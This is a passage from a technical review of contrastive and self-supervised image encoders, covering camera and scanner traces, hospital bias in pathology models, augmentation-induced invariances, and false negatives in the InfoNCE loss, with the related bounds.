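A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet-1k class. They then recompressed every image, using its class's setting with probability p and a randomly drawn setting otherwise, so V roughly equals p. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each version of the dataset, using class labels and no contrastive loss.

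As p rose and JPEG settings became more strongly associated with classes, the networks became better at identifying the settings, and the settings interfered more with their predictions. Strong associations lowered accuracy on the original test pictures but raised it on test pictures recompressed with the same pairing of settings and classes. A developer who tested on data from the same source would therefore have seen an improvement.

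The networks also became better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, although the experiment had tied only JPEG settings to the classes. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that learning one kind of shortcut makes a network more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general. Probes at successive depths support this. After two of the five blocks of layers, all the networks they probed represented the JPEG setting well. The information then faded in the deeper layers of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept getting clearer in one trained with a strong association between JPEG settings and classes.

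The results also held for two vision transformers, and when resizing replaced compression. It is less clear how much of ordinary encoders' sensitivity this mechanism explains, because the associations that clearly reduced accuracy were much stronger than the natural one in ImageNet. At p = 0, where no association remained, the network identified JPEG settings at close to chance, and less accurately than a network trained on the original files. This fits the explanation, but random recompression is also a distortion that teaches a network to ignore JPEG settings, which may have contributed to this result.

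### The same test with captions

Captioned web images have no class labels, so for CLIP-style training Stojnić and colleagues used topic-modelling software to sort captions into 6,238 topics. They used about 40 million images from Re-LAION-2B, a public web collection, whose files still contained the camera settings. Pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds had different exposure times from pictures of kitchens.

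The researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million each from these images. One was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings (manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity combined). For the strong set, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, which raised V to 0.396. For the weak set, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166.

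They then trained encoders on each set with CLIP's contrastive loss. If an image has traces of a long lens, a football caption is more likely to be its match than the other captions in the batch, so the encoder can use those traces to pick the positive. Encoders trained on the strong set were consistently the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognising content. Those trained on the weak set recognised content best and tended to be the least affected by camera type. Results from two other architectures were consistent with these.

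This is the most direct evidence for contrastive pretraining, but it has limits. Linear probes for the camera settings showed no clear pattern, so the evidence comes from the distraction test. Selecting images by topic also changes the content the encoder is trained on, which might explain some of the difference in recognition. The batches held 320 pairs, about a hundredth as many as CLIP's.

Stojnić and colleagues say that encoders trained on images alone are less sensitive to these traces because they have no labels or captions to predict. But two views of one photograph come from the same camera, so a camera trace also helps to match them. The 2025 study had proposed instead that image-only methods distort their training pictures heavily enough to damage the traces. To test this, Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP models on 15 million pairs with and without colour changes, greyscale conversion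 and blur. The distortions greatly reduced processing traces and their effect on predictions, but reduced camera traces less consistently. SigLIP encodes relatively little about JPEG settings even though it is trained without heavy distortions, so distortion can't be the whole explanation.

### Remedies and what they cost

Stojnić and colleagues applied the same three distortions when training with labels on the original ImageNet. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to cameras, while all three together reduced both.

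One remedy for encoders that are already trained adds a linear layer after the frozen encoder and trains it in alternating steps. First, a classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The classifier then stays fixed while the layer learns to make the classifier's answers uninformative. The layer's loss also pushes apart embeddings that share a JPEG setting and keeps each embedding close to the encoder's original output.

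The table shows both remedies on a ResNet-50, in percent. Distraction is the gap in percentage points between the favourable and unfavourable arrangements.

| Remedy | Content accuracy | JPEG setting identified (chance 17) | Manufacturer identified (chance 11) | JPEG distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 37.3 | 23.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Distortions | 77.3 | 30.7 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
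| Added layer | 77.2 | 31.2 | 19.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 24.7 | 18.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Each remedy lowers accuracy by about one point, and using both lowers it by 1.7 points. They remove much of the distraction, but a probe can still find traces of it. The layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also made the network less sensitive to cameras. On released encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, the layer maintained or slightly improved content accuracy.

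Stojnić and colleagues found that the distortions also improved accuracy on unusual test images, from 34.5% to 37.7% on a set of artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Those gains may not come from removing traces, since training on greyscale pictures should help with sketches anyway. The added layer helped the most sensitive encoders most, and sometimes made less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, worse.

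Sensitivity to fine pixel patterns can help detect AI-generated images, a task on which CLIP's frozen embeddings do well. Stojnić and colleagues classified pictures as real or generated by their nearest neighbour in embedding space. With a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the method averaged 57.3% across 19 test sets, not much better than guessing. Networks from the experiment that tied JPEG settings to classes did better, which supports the idea that the same sensitivity helps with both tasks. Removing the traces might therefore weaken a detector built on the encoder.

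Training on generated images does not remove the sensitivity either. A network trained only on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same JPEG setting, still identified JPEG settings 29.9% of the time. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces traces from the photographs it was trained on. Networks may also retain some fine pixel detail even when it does not correlate with content, in which case this explanation would account for less of the result.

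### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, which many hospitals now scan. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation with no biological meaning. If one hospital supplies mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. COVID-19 classifiers have done much the same with chest X-rays.

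In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), embeddings clustered more strongly by hospital than by cancer type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, that study covered ten encoders, and the hospital could be identified with 93–99% accuracy using all but one.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 encoders on 20,400 image tiles of lymph node tissue from the Camelyon collection. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital from the encoders' features with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the hospitals) of 91% to nearly 100%. DINOv2, trained on ordinary photographs, also reached 91%. Since the hospital can be identified even without pathology training, the more important question is whether the hospital or the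 disease has more influence on the similarity between tiles.

The usual measure of that is the robustness index. Among each tile's nearest neighbours, it counts those with the same diagnosis from another hospital (S) and those with a different diagnosis from the same hospital (D), then adds up the counts over all tiles:

Robustness index = S / (S + D)

An index of 1 means that disease dominates, and 0 means that the hospital does. The index counts only neighbours that match a tile on either disease or hospital, but not both. Grisi and colleagues found that, for every encoder, more than half of the Camelyon tiles had no such neighbour and were therefore excluded. The excluded tiles also differed between encoders, which makes comparisons between encoders unreliable.

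For each tile, their alternative computes d_S, the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and d_D, the average distance to the five nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The tile's score is (d_D − d_S)/(d_D + d_S), which is negative when the tiles from the same hospital are closer on average. The best encoder by this measure was Virchow2, with 12.9% of tiles scoring zero or below, and the worst was Hibou-L, with 99.3%.

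Hibou-L nevertheless separated tumour from normal tissue with 97% balanced accuracy, because most of a tile's nearest neighbours share both its hospital and its diagnosis. An ordinary test on these hospitals would therefore not reveal the problem, which appears when hospital and diagnosis are associated in the data for a downstream task. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which this association was increasingly strong. Encoders with higher scores lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three benchmarks. The correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 for hospitals or cohorts the probes had not seen.

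### Effects on diagnosis and attempts at correction

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a similar test with diagnoses of whole slides. They used six frozen encoders and four collections of skin, breast and lung tissue, each from two hospitals. A trainable component combined the embeddings of a slide's tiles into one prediction. Across training sets of the same size, the researchers raised the association between hospital and diagnosis (Cramér's V) from 0 to 1. They kept it at 0 in the test slides.

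Balanced accuracy fell as V rose, substantially for most combinations of encoder and collection. With the same combining component, it averaged 85.0% for CONCH and 67.3% for KAIKO across the range of V and the four collections. These averages partly reflect how well each encoder performed before any association was added. CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders trained on images and text, encoded the least information about the hospital, although caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to cameras in ordinary photographs. Two encoders are too few to show that captions help in pathology.

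They also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes each hospital's shift and scaling from the embeddings. Averaged accuracy fell in 34 of 48 comparisons, and the mean change was a loss of 0.63 points. The effect ranged from a gain of 7.8 points on one breast cancer collection to a loss of 8.5 on another. One possible reason is that when most malignant slides come from one hospital, that hospital's average embedding also reflects malignancy, so correcting for the hospital can remove part of the disease signal.

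Fine-tuning the encoder itself has produced better results. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of one encoder, Phikon-v2, clustered partly by hospital but not by the presence of cancer. Afterwards they clustered by the presence of cancer instead of by hospital, even though fine-tuning had used no data from those hospitals. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6.

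Filiot and colleagues report no overall trade-off, although a few encoders did slightly worse on individual benchmarks. They work at or with Waiv, the company that developed the method. They note that the robustness index does not directly measure diagnostic accuracy at a new hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports a higher index for every encoder, by 0.048 to 0.366, but on one collection all of them became slightly worse at grouping tissue by class.

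Hospital differences sometimes have a smaller effect. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 types of soft tissue tumour, the embeddings of two leading encoders reflected biology more than staining or scanning. But even the best encoders lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the lost accuracy without any change to the encoder.

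## Matching pairs that teach the wrong similarities

Traces left by a camera or scanner appear in both halves of a positive pair, so an encoder can use them to find the match. The contrastive loss also pulls the embeddings of the two halves together, which discourages the encoder from recording anything that differs between them, such as colour when the program turns one view of a yellow flower blue. Researchers call this insensitivity invariance. The rule for making pairs is therefore a guess, made before pretraining, about which differences no later task will need.

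### What cropping and colour changes remove

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, separated the effects of the usual distortions. They pretrained three networks on ImageNet with MoCo v2, a contrastive method that uses embeddings from recent batches as negatives. One network was trained with only crops and mirror-image flips, another with only colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur, and the third with the default mixture of both. They then froze the networks and trained linear predictors on the embeddings.

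| Task | Crops and flips | Colour changes and blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species (accuracy) | 74% | 20% | 83% |
| Facial landmarks (R²) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Body pose (R²) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A network with random weights reached 21% on the flowers, so training with colour changes alone did not help with that task. Training with crops hurt predictions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, whose positions shift from crop to crop. In computer-rendered scenes, the network trained on crops predicted an object's colour with an R² of 0.93, against 0.56 for the network trained on colour changes. The network trained on colour changes was better at predicting the object's rotation about one axis, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.66.

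But adding colour changes to the crops raised flower accuracy from 74% to 83%, even though colour helps to identify flowers. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour alone. Changing the colours prevents this, so the encoder loses some colour information but has to learn more about shape and texture. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives another reason to distort heavily. Strongly distorted views of two different cars may look almost alike, so training the encoder to match each view with its own original indirectly brings the representations of the two cars closer together.

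The right distortions therefore depend on the subject. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) trained small SimCLR networks on photographs of 4,271 plant species and classified test pictures by their nearest neighbours. With crops and flips alone, accuracy was 3.7%. Adding colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur raised it to 10.0%. The best recipe, at 10.4%, kept the colour changes but replaced greyscale and blur with two other distortions, one that reduced the number of colour levels and one that rotated, shifted and stretched the image. Adding greyscale back lowered accuracy by half a point, and adding blur back lowered it by 1.6 points. These are small differences between weak networks, but they fit the idea that blur destroys leaf veins and other fine texture.

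Cropping apparently does not harm object detection after fine-tuning, even though detection requires drawing a box around each object and an object's position differs between crops. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a detector built on MoCo v2 had an average precision of 40.1 on COCO, against 39.7 for one built on a network pretrained with labels. Detectors built on three older contrastive methods scored 0.3 to 1.1 points below the one pretrained with labels. Fine-tuning may restore information about position, which is impossible when the encoder is frozen, as in the landmark test. The comparison doesn't include an encoder pretrained without crops, so it can't isolate the effect of cropping.

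### How much should a pair share?

Tian and colleagues proposed a general rule: the two views should share what the downstream task needs and nothing else. They state it with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. If x is the original input, v₁ and v₂ are its views and y is the label of the later task, the best views

minimise I(v₁; v₂) subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

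Under the constraint, each view must still contain as much information about the label as the original does. The rule assumes that the encoder keeps everything the views share and nothing else.

Suppose flowers come in eight shapes and four colours, each is photographed with one of two cameras, and every combination is equally common. Shape then carries 3 bits of information, colour 2 and camera 1. Two undistorted crops of a photo that preserve all of this information share 6 bits. A task that depends only on shape requires 3 of them, and the other 3 can mislead a classifier trained on few labels. A task that depends on shape and colour requires 5. If distortions destroy the colour, the crops share only the 4 bits for shape and camera. They then lack the colour information required for the second task but still share the camera information, which is useless for both.

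Tian and colleagues varied the distance between two patches cut from the same picture. As expected, accuracy rose and then fell as the distance grew, since close patches shared too much information and distant ones too little. Across offsets from 64 to 384 pixels, accuracy on two image collections peaked at 128.

They also made videos of handwritten digits moving over photographs and controlled which properties the two halves of a pair shared. Random guessing among the ten digits or ten background classes would be wrong 90% of the time.

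| Shared within the pair | Digit errors | Background errors | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

Properties that differed within a pair mostly vanished from the embedding, as the theory predicts. In the last row, however, the views shared all three properties, yet the embedding preserved only the background, probably because the background alone was enough to find the match. This is called feature suppression, and it violates the assumption that an encoder keeps everything the views share. Both views must contain a useful property for the encoder to learn it, but that does not guarantee that it will.

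Applying the rule also requires knowing the task. Tian and colleagues trained a program to transform the colours of pictures so that the views shared less information. When the program was given ordinary red, green and blue channels, it raised later accuracy from 81.5% to 82.4% if trained without labels, and to 86.0% if trained with 5,000 labelled pictures. When it was given channels that already separated brightness from colour, the version trained without labels lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%, because nothing stopped it from removing information the task needed.

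Someone pretraining an encoder for many unknown tasks has no such labels. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* that no single set of invariances can suit every task. When they added random rotation to MoCo's distortions, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying which of four orientations a picture was in fell from 61.1% to 43.3%. Object recognition accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

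In one control, both views of a picture had the same rotation, so the loss no longer rewarded the encoder for ignoring it. The probe's accuracy still recovered only to 45.5%, which suggests that this reward was not the only cause of the drop. Distortions change the training data as well as the definition of a match. Accuracy probably did not recover fully because an encoder trained on pictures at every angle never learns which way up things normally are.

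One remedy, Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), attaches several output heads to one encoder. One head learns to ignore every distortion, while each of the others learns to detect one of them. For the rotation head, for example, the positive has the same rotation as the anchor but different colours, and views of the same picture at other rotations are negatives. The shared encoder has to keep enough information for all the heads. With a rotation head, LooC identified the orientation 65.2% of the time and objects 80.2% of the time.

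On a collection of about 1,000 species, a version that joins the features from all the heads reached 46.1%, ten points more than ordinary MoCo. Much of that gain came from using all the distortions and several heads, since MoCo scored 43.4% when it had these too, against 45.9% for the other method. Ericsson and Gouk got a similar benefit by joining the embeddings of their three networks. The combination scored 0.65 on facial landmarks and 81% on flowers, compared with 0.52 and 83% for three joined default networks of the same size.

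With enough data, developers may be able to drop most of the distortions. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) trained DINOv2 on ImageNet-22k using only fixed-scale crops and masking, which hides parts of the picture. The model reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe. In earlier work on smaller collections, removing even one standard distortion could lower accuracy by ten points.

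Moutakanni and colleagues also applied the same colour changes and blur to both views of a picture, which varies the training data without training the encoder to ignore the changes. Scores on four chest X-ray collections rose by 0.5 to 2.3 points, while accuracy on company logos and traffic signs fell by 1.9 and 1.4 points. They conclude that distortions help mainly by enlarging the dataset. But DINOv2 uses no negatives, so the result may not carry over to SimCLR. Moummad and colleagues' 3.7% with crops and flips alone suggests that small contrastive runs still need the distortions.

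### Crops that show different objects

Sometimes the two images in a matching pair show different things. One crop of a living room may contain a chair and another a table, and the loss then trains the model to represent chairs and tables similarly. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argued that contrastive methods had avoided this problem largely because ImageNet pictures usually have a single object in the middle.

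Purushwalkam and Gupta first measured which changes to an object encoders had learned to ignore. For each class, they found the ten units that responded most consistently as an object changed, and expressed that consistency as a percentage of the maximum. When something partly hid the object, MoCo v2 scored 84.2% and a network trained with labels scored 80.9%. This makes sense, since a crop also hides part of an object. When the viewpoint changed, MoCo v2 scored 85.2% and the labelled network 89.5%. MoCo v2 also scored lower across different objects of the same class, which contrastive training treats as negatives. The four-point gap on viewpoint looks like a weakness, though Purushwalkam and Gupta describe it as a failure to capture viewpoint invariance.

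To test the effect of cluttered scenes, researchers pretrained one MoCo v2 encoder on 118,000 full COCO photographs and another on 118,000 single objects cut out of COCO photographs. They then trained linear classifiers on each encoder's features for Pascal VOC. On full Pascal pictures, the encoder trained on scenes did better, with a mean average precision of 64.4 against 59.6 for the encoder trained on single objects. On single objects cut out of Pascal pictures, it did worse, with 71.9 against 75.3. In a full picture, the surroundings help to identify an object, which can hide an encoder's difficulty in telling chairs from tables.

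The encoder trained on cut-out objects might have scored higher on the second test only because the test pictures looked like its training data. To check this, Purushwalkam and Gupta compared the two encoders on full pictures containing either a table or a chair but not both. The encoder trained on cut-outs still scored higher, but only by 74.9 to 73.6, so the resemblance may account for part of the larger gap on the second test.

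Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, dispute that matching crops with little overlap harms performance on later tasks. Each default crop covers at least 20% of the picture, and they found that two such crops almost always overlap. When they forced the overlap to be small, the training loss rose but performance on later tasks stayed stable. Even separate patches of one picture share lighting, colours and viewpoint, so matching them can still teach the encoder something.

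Their linear-probe results partly match the earlier ones. An encoder pretrained on COCO scored 6.3 points lower on pet breeds than one pretrained on the same number of ImageNet pictures, and 5.1 points higher on full Pascal scenes. After fine-tuning for object detection, both scored 53.0. Cluttered pretraining pictures therefore seem to matter mainly for frozen encoders that must recognise single objects. The role of mismatched crops is less certain, because a measure of overlap doesn't detect when overlapping crops have different main objects.

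Video provides positive pairs with less guesswork. Purushwalkam and Gupta tracked regions through videos and paired views of the same region at least 40 frames apart. Compared with MoCo v2 trained on single frames from the same videos, this raised the viewpoint score from 81.6% to 85.0% and precision on cut-out Pascal objects from 70.9 to 75.9. Pairing whole frames without tracking also improved the viewpoint score but slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy.

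### Has the gap in fine-grained recognition closed?

Even when both crops show the same bird, the pair may not teach an encoder to distinguish the bird's species from a similar one. In Cole and colleagues' iNat21 experiments, SimCLR scored about 30 points lower than a network trained with labels, and BYOL, a newer method that uses no negative examples, scored about 25 points lower.

Recent encoders trained without labels have passed that labelled network's accuracy of 79.1%. A linear probe on *DINOv3* identified 89.8% of iNat21 pictures correctly, while the best encoder trained with weak supervision, such as captions, reached 87.0%. Pretraining without labels therefore doesn't have to lose the differences between species. But DINOv3 is far larger than Cole and colleagues' networks and belongs to a family of methods that train without negatives, so its score doesn't show that the weakness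 in SimCLR has been fixed.

Moummad and colleagues trained an encoder without labels on 1.1 million plant photographs and compared it with Pl@ntCLEF, an encoder of the same size that others had pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned on labelled plants. With one labelled example per class, their encoder was right 73.4% of the time on photographs from the Pl@ntNet app, against 72.9% for Pl@ntCLEF, a difference well within the error. Pl@ntCLEF did better on medicinal leaves (93.6% to 85.9%) and on diseased plants (38.8% to 31.5%).

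An encoder pretrained with the same label-free method on ImageNet scored 32.8% on the Pl@ntNet pictures. Moummad and colleagues attribute their encoder's higher score to pretraining on plant photographs, but they also changed the distortions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Captions that leave things out or describe something else

When images are paired with captions, each pair shares only what the caption describes. Training gives the encoder little pressure to represent details that captions leave out, so it may be less accurate on tasks such as counting, locating objects or telling similar species apart.

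A caption that describes a different picture does more direct harm. In the earlier worked example of the InfoNCE loss, the temperature was 0.1, and the anchor had a similarity of 0.8 to the positive and 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2 to the negatives. Suppose the anchor is a photograph whose web page supplied the wrong caption, so the loss treats the text with similarity 0.1 as the positive. The text with similarity 0.8 describes the photograph correctly but belongs to another pair in the batch, so the loss treats it as a negative. The loss for this anchor rises from 0.31 to 7.3. Training pulls the photograph towards the wrong caption 3.7 times as hard as it would have pulled it towards the right one, and 73% of the push away from the negatives is directed at the correct description.

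Isolated mistakes of this kind affect training in different directions and may largely cancel out over millions of pairs, but repeated ones do not. If thousands of unrelated product photographs are paired with the same line about free delivery, training moves all their representations towards that of the one text.

Filters such as DataComp's remove a share of pairs that their designers fixed in advance, so that share does not measure how many captions are wrong. Rewriting captions with a captioning model can replace a wrong match with a plausible one and keep the image in the collection. But the image and its new caption share only the details the model included, and if the model describes every bird as "a bird", rewriting can erase a species name that the original caption got right.

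## Negatives that are really matches

Even when every positive pair is correct, some negatives match the anchor because the program draws them at random without using labels. Researchers call these false negatives, and they call drawing one a class collision. With a batch of 256 images, SimCLR gives each anchor 510 negatives. If the images fall into 10 equally common classes, about 51 of those negatives share the anchor's class. With 1,000 equally common classes, the average is about 0.5.

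For K independent draws from C equally common classes, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − 1/C)^K

With 510 independent draws and 1,000 classes, the chance of at least one false negative, meaning a negative from the anchor's own class, is 40%. SimCLR uses two views of every other image in the batch, so its false negatives come in pairs. This lowers the chance to about 23% but leaves the average number per anchor at about 0.5. At SimCLR's default batch size, each anchor has 8,190 negatives, and with 1,000 classes about eight of them are false.

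Even eight false negatives among 8,190 negatives can matter, because the InfoNCE loss pushes hardest on the negatives nearest the anchor, and false negatives tend to be near it. The table shows the false negatives' share of the total push if each has a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor and every true negative has a similarity of 0.

| False negatives among 510 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 23% |
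| 51 | 23% | 94% |

Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) describe two kinds of harm in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*. Treating two images of dogs as a negative pair discourages the encoder from representing what dogs have in common. It also slows training because the loss makes conflicting demands. For example, it may pull the representation of one dog's head toward that of the same dog's fur while pushing it away from that of similar fur on another dog.

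### A floor under the contrastive loss

Arora and colleagues worked out how collisions affect the link between the contrastive loss and later classification. Their simplest case has one negative per anchor. Write f(x) for the embedding of an input x, and let v be the margin by which the anchor x is more similar to its positive x⁺ than to its negative x⁻:

v = f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(x⁻)

The loss for one anchor is ℓ(v) = log₂(1 + e^(−v)), which is the InfoNCE loss with one negative, a temperature of 1 and logarithms to base 2. It equals 1 when v is 0. Because the loss is convex (its graph curves upward), Jensen's inequality implies that the average of ℓ(v) over many draws is at least as large as ℓ of the average v.

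As before, the anchor and the positive are independent draws from one latent class. The negative comes from a class chosen separately with the same frequencies. The two classes coincide with probability τ, the collision probability. The average contrastive loss L therefore splits into two parts:

L = τ · L_same + (1 − τ) · L_diff

Now hold the anchor and the two classes fixed, and average over the positive and the negative. The positive's average embedding is μ₊, the mean of its class, and the negative's is μ₋, so the average margin is f(x)·(μ₊ − μ₋). In a collision, μ₊ and μ₋ are the same point and the average margin is 0, so Jensen's inequality gives L_same ≥ 1. When the classes differ, it gives L_diff ≥ L_sup. Here L_sup is the loss of a simple classifier that assigns each input to the more similar of two class means, averaged over pairs of classes. Substituting both results gives L ≥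 τ + (1 − τ) · L_sup, or

L_sup ≤ (L − τ) / (1 − τ)

With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.55 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.5.

Since L_sup cannot be negative, L cannot fall below τ for any encoder. This is because the positive and the negative in a collision come from the same class, so neither is more similar to the anchor on average. With two equally common classes, the lower bound is 0.5.

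The loss from collisions rises further above 1 when the embeddings within a class are spread out. Arora and colleagues give a two-class example in which this causes training to select the wrong encoder. One encoder allows perfect classification using class means but spreads the members of each class widely. The other maps every input to zero, so it can't distinguish the classes, but it has the lower contrastive loss.

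The guarantee covers only tasks that use the latent classes, so if one of these classes is "dog", the guarantee does not cover telling beagles from terriers. It is also an average over pairs of classes, weighted by how common the classes are in the pretraining data, so a pair of rare diseases has little effect on it.

Good average accuracy on two-class tasks may not carry over to harder tasks. Arora and colleagues trained a contrastive encoder on CIFAR-100, using labels to choose positives from the same class, as the proof requires. With class means as the classifier, the encoder averaged 92.0% on two-class tasks, against 95.9% for an ordinary supervised network. On all 100 classes, with each mean computed from five labelled pictures, the encoder scored 25.0% and the supervised network 67.3%.

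### Subtracting the expected matches

In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang and colleagues changed the loss to allow for collisions without identifying them. Random draws from an unlabelled collection are a mixture. If the anchor's class makes up a share τ of the data, then

p = τ · p₊ + (1 − τ) · p₋

where p is the distribution of all the data, p₊ that of the anchor's class and p₋ that of everything else. The program can sample from p, and it treats distorted copies of the anchor as samples from p₊. It has no way to sample from p₋ directly, but rearranging the equation gives p₋ = (p − τ · p₊)/(1 − τ).

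Apply this to the InfoNCE loss. Let P be exp(s₊/t), the term for the positive, and let A be the average of exp(sⱼ/t) over the K negatives. The average over true negatives alone should be about

G = (A − τ · P) / (1 − τ)

The standard loss is −log[P/(P + K·A)], and the debiased loss replaces A with G. In a small batch, G can fall below zero, which is impossible for an average of exponentials. The program therefore keeps G from going below e^(−1/t), its value if every negative had the lowest possible similarity, −1.

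In the earlier example, with three negatives and t = 0.5, P is 4.95 and A is 1.98. If τ is 0.1, then G = (1.98 − 0.50)/0.9 = 1.65, and the loss falls from 0.79 to 0.69.

Differentiating the new loss shows that each negative keeps its share of the total push, so the correction does not identify the false negative. If the nearest negative is another beagle, training still pushes it hardest. The correction mainly changes when the pushing stops. In this example, once A has fallen to about 0.62, G reaches its floor and the negatives receive no further push. The formula therefore allows a share τ of the negatives to be as similar to the anchor as the positive is.

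In 2020, this small change to the code raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL10, a partly labelled image collection, by 4.26 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised another contrastive method's accuracy from 73.58% to 74.6% with τ = 0.01, the correct value for 100 equally common classes, and to 73.86% with τ = 0.005. For sentence embeddings, the new loss improved results on four of six tasks.

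Someone with unlabelled data does not know τ, and a single value may not suit every anchor. In the earlier hospital example, about 95% of the negatives for a normal scan are false, but only 1% are false for a scan showing a rare disease. A value of τ that suits normal scans makes far too large a correction for scans of rare diseases. Chuang and colleagues assume nearly equal class frequencies in their theory, though they also report gains on unbalanced collections.

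### Do more negatives hurt?

Each added negative may be a false one, and Arora and colleagues argued that beyond some threshold more negatives can reduce later accuracy. When they extended their bound to many negatives, the term for spread within classes grew roughly in proportion to K/C, the ratio of negatives to classes, when there were far fewer negatives than classes. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 and on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, adding negatives stopped helping after a point.

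Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, argue that there is a trade-off. Too few negatives leave many classes out of each comparison, so the encoder gets little practice at separating them from the anchor's class. Drawing at least one example from each of 99 other classes takes about 510 random draws on average. Too many negatives cause collisions. For C equally common classes, they proved that

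L_sup ≤ [ 4(C − 1)H / ( K(1 − τ_K) ) ] · (L − τ_K)

Here τ_K is the chance of at least one collision, given by the formula at the start of this section, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(C − 1). L_sup is now the loss for classification among all C classes. As K increases, the factor in square brackets first shrinks because coverage improves, then grows as 1 − τ_K approaches zero. It is smallest when K is about equal to C.

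An upper bound can get worse while actual performance does not. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and SimCLR's default of 8,190 negatives, the factor in the bound is about 160 times its minimum, yet SimCLR performs well at that setting.

To show that the trade-off can occur, Ash and colleagues constructed two encoders. The bad encoder merges the classes in pairs, so a classifier cannot tell the two classes in a pair apart. The good encoder separates all the classes, but its embeddings vary slightly in length. With few negatives, the anchor's partner class rarely appears among them, so the bad encoder has the lower contrastive loss. With a moderate number, the good encoder does. With a very large number, nearly every set of negatives includes an example from the anchor's own class, and the variation within classes raises the good encoder's loss above the bad encoder's.

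Most training programs set the number of negatives by the batch size, but Ash and colleagues varied the two separately and got mixed results. When the task was to identify which Wikipedia article a sentence came from, accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives, peaked and then declined slowly. The best number of negatives increased with the number of articles. With 200 articles and 1,000 negatives, about five negatives per anchor would be false, and using labels to exclude these collisions improved accuracy by 1.5%. Even without collisions, accuracy still declined slightly after its peak.

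The decline did not appear on images. When positives were made with SimCLR's usual distortions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers tended to rise with both batch size and the number of negatives. When positives were different pictures of the same class, accuracy on the house numbers hardly changed.

Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt In Contrastive Learning?*, proved that in an idealised case the number of negatives makes no difference to later classification. They studied the encoder with the lowest possible contrastive loss, assuming unlimited data and that the encoder can map any input to any embedding of length 1. They also assumed that each input belongs to exactly one class, that all classes are equally common and, as in the other two analyses, that the positive is drawn independently from the anchor's class.

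The proof first replaces all the embeddings in one class with the embedding of a randomly chosen member. On average this does not raise the loss, so at least one choice of member leaves it no higher. Repeating this for every class reduces each one to a single point. The loss is then lowest when the points are equally far apart and as distant as possible, with a similarity of −1/(C − 1) between any two. This arrangement is the same for every K.

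False negatives do no damage here because they are chosen in the same way as positives. An encoder that spreads photographs of beagles apart separates an anchor from its positives as much as from its false negatives, so it cannot lower the loss this way. In SimCLR, however, an encoder can lower the loss by keeping two crops of one photograph together while moving every other beagle away.

The two sides also prove different kinds of result:

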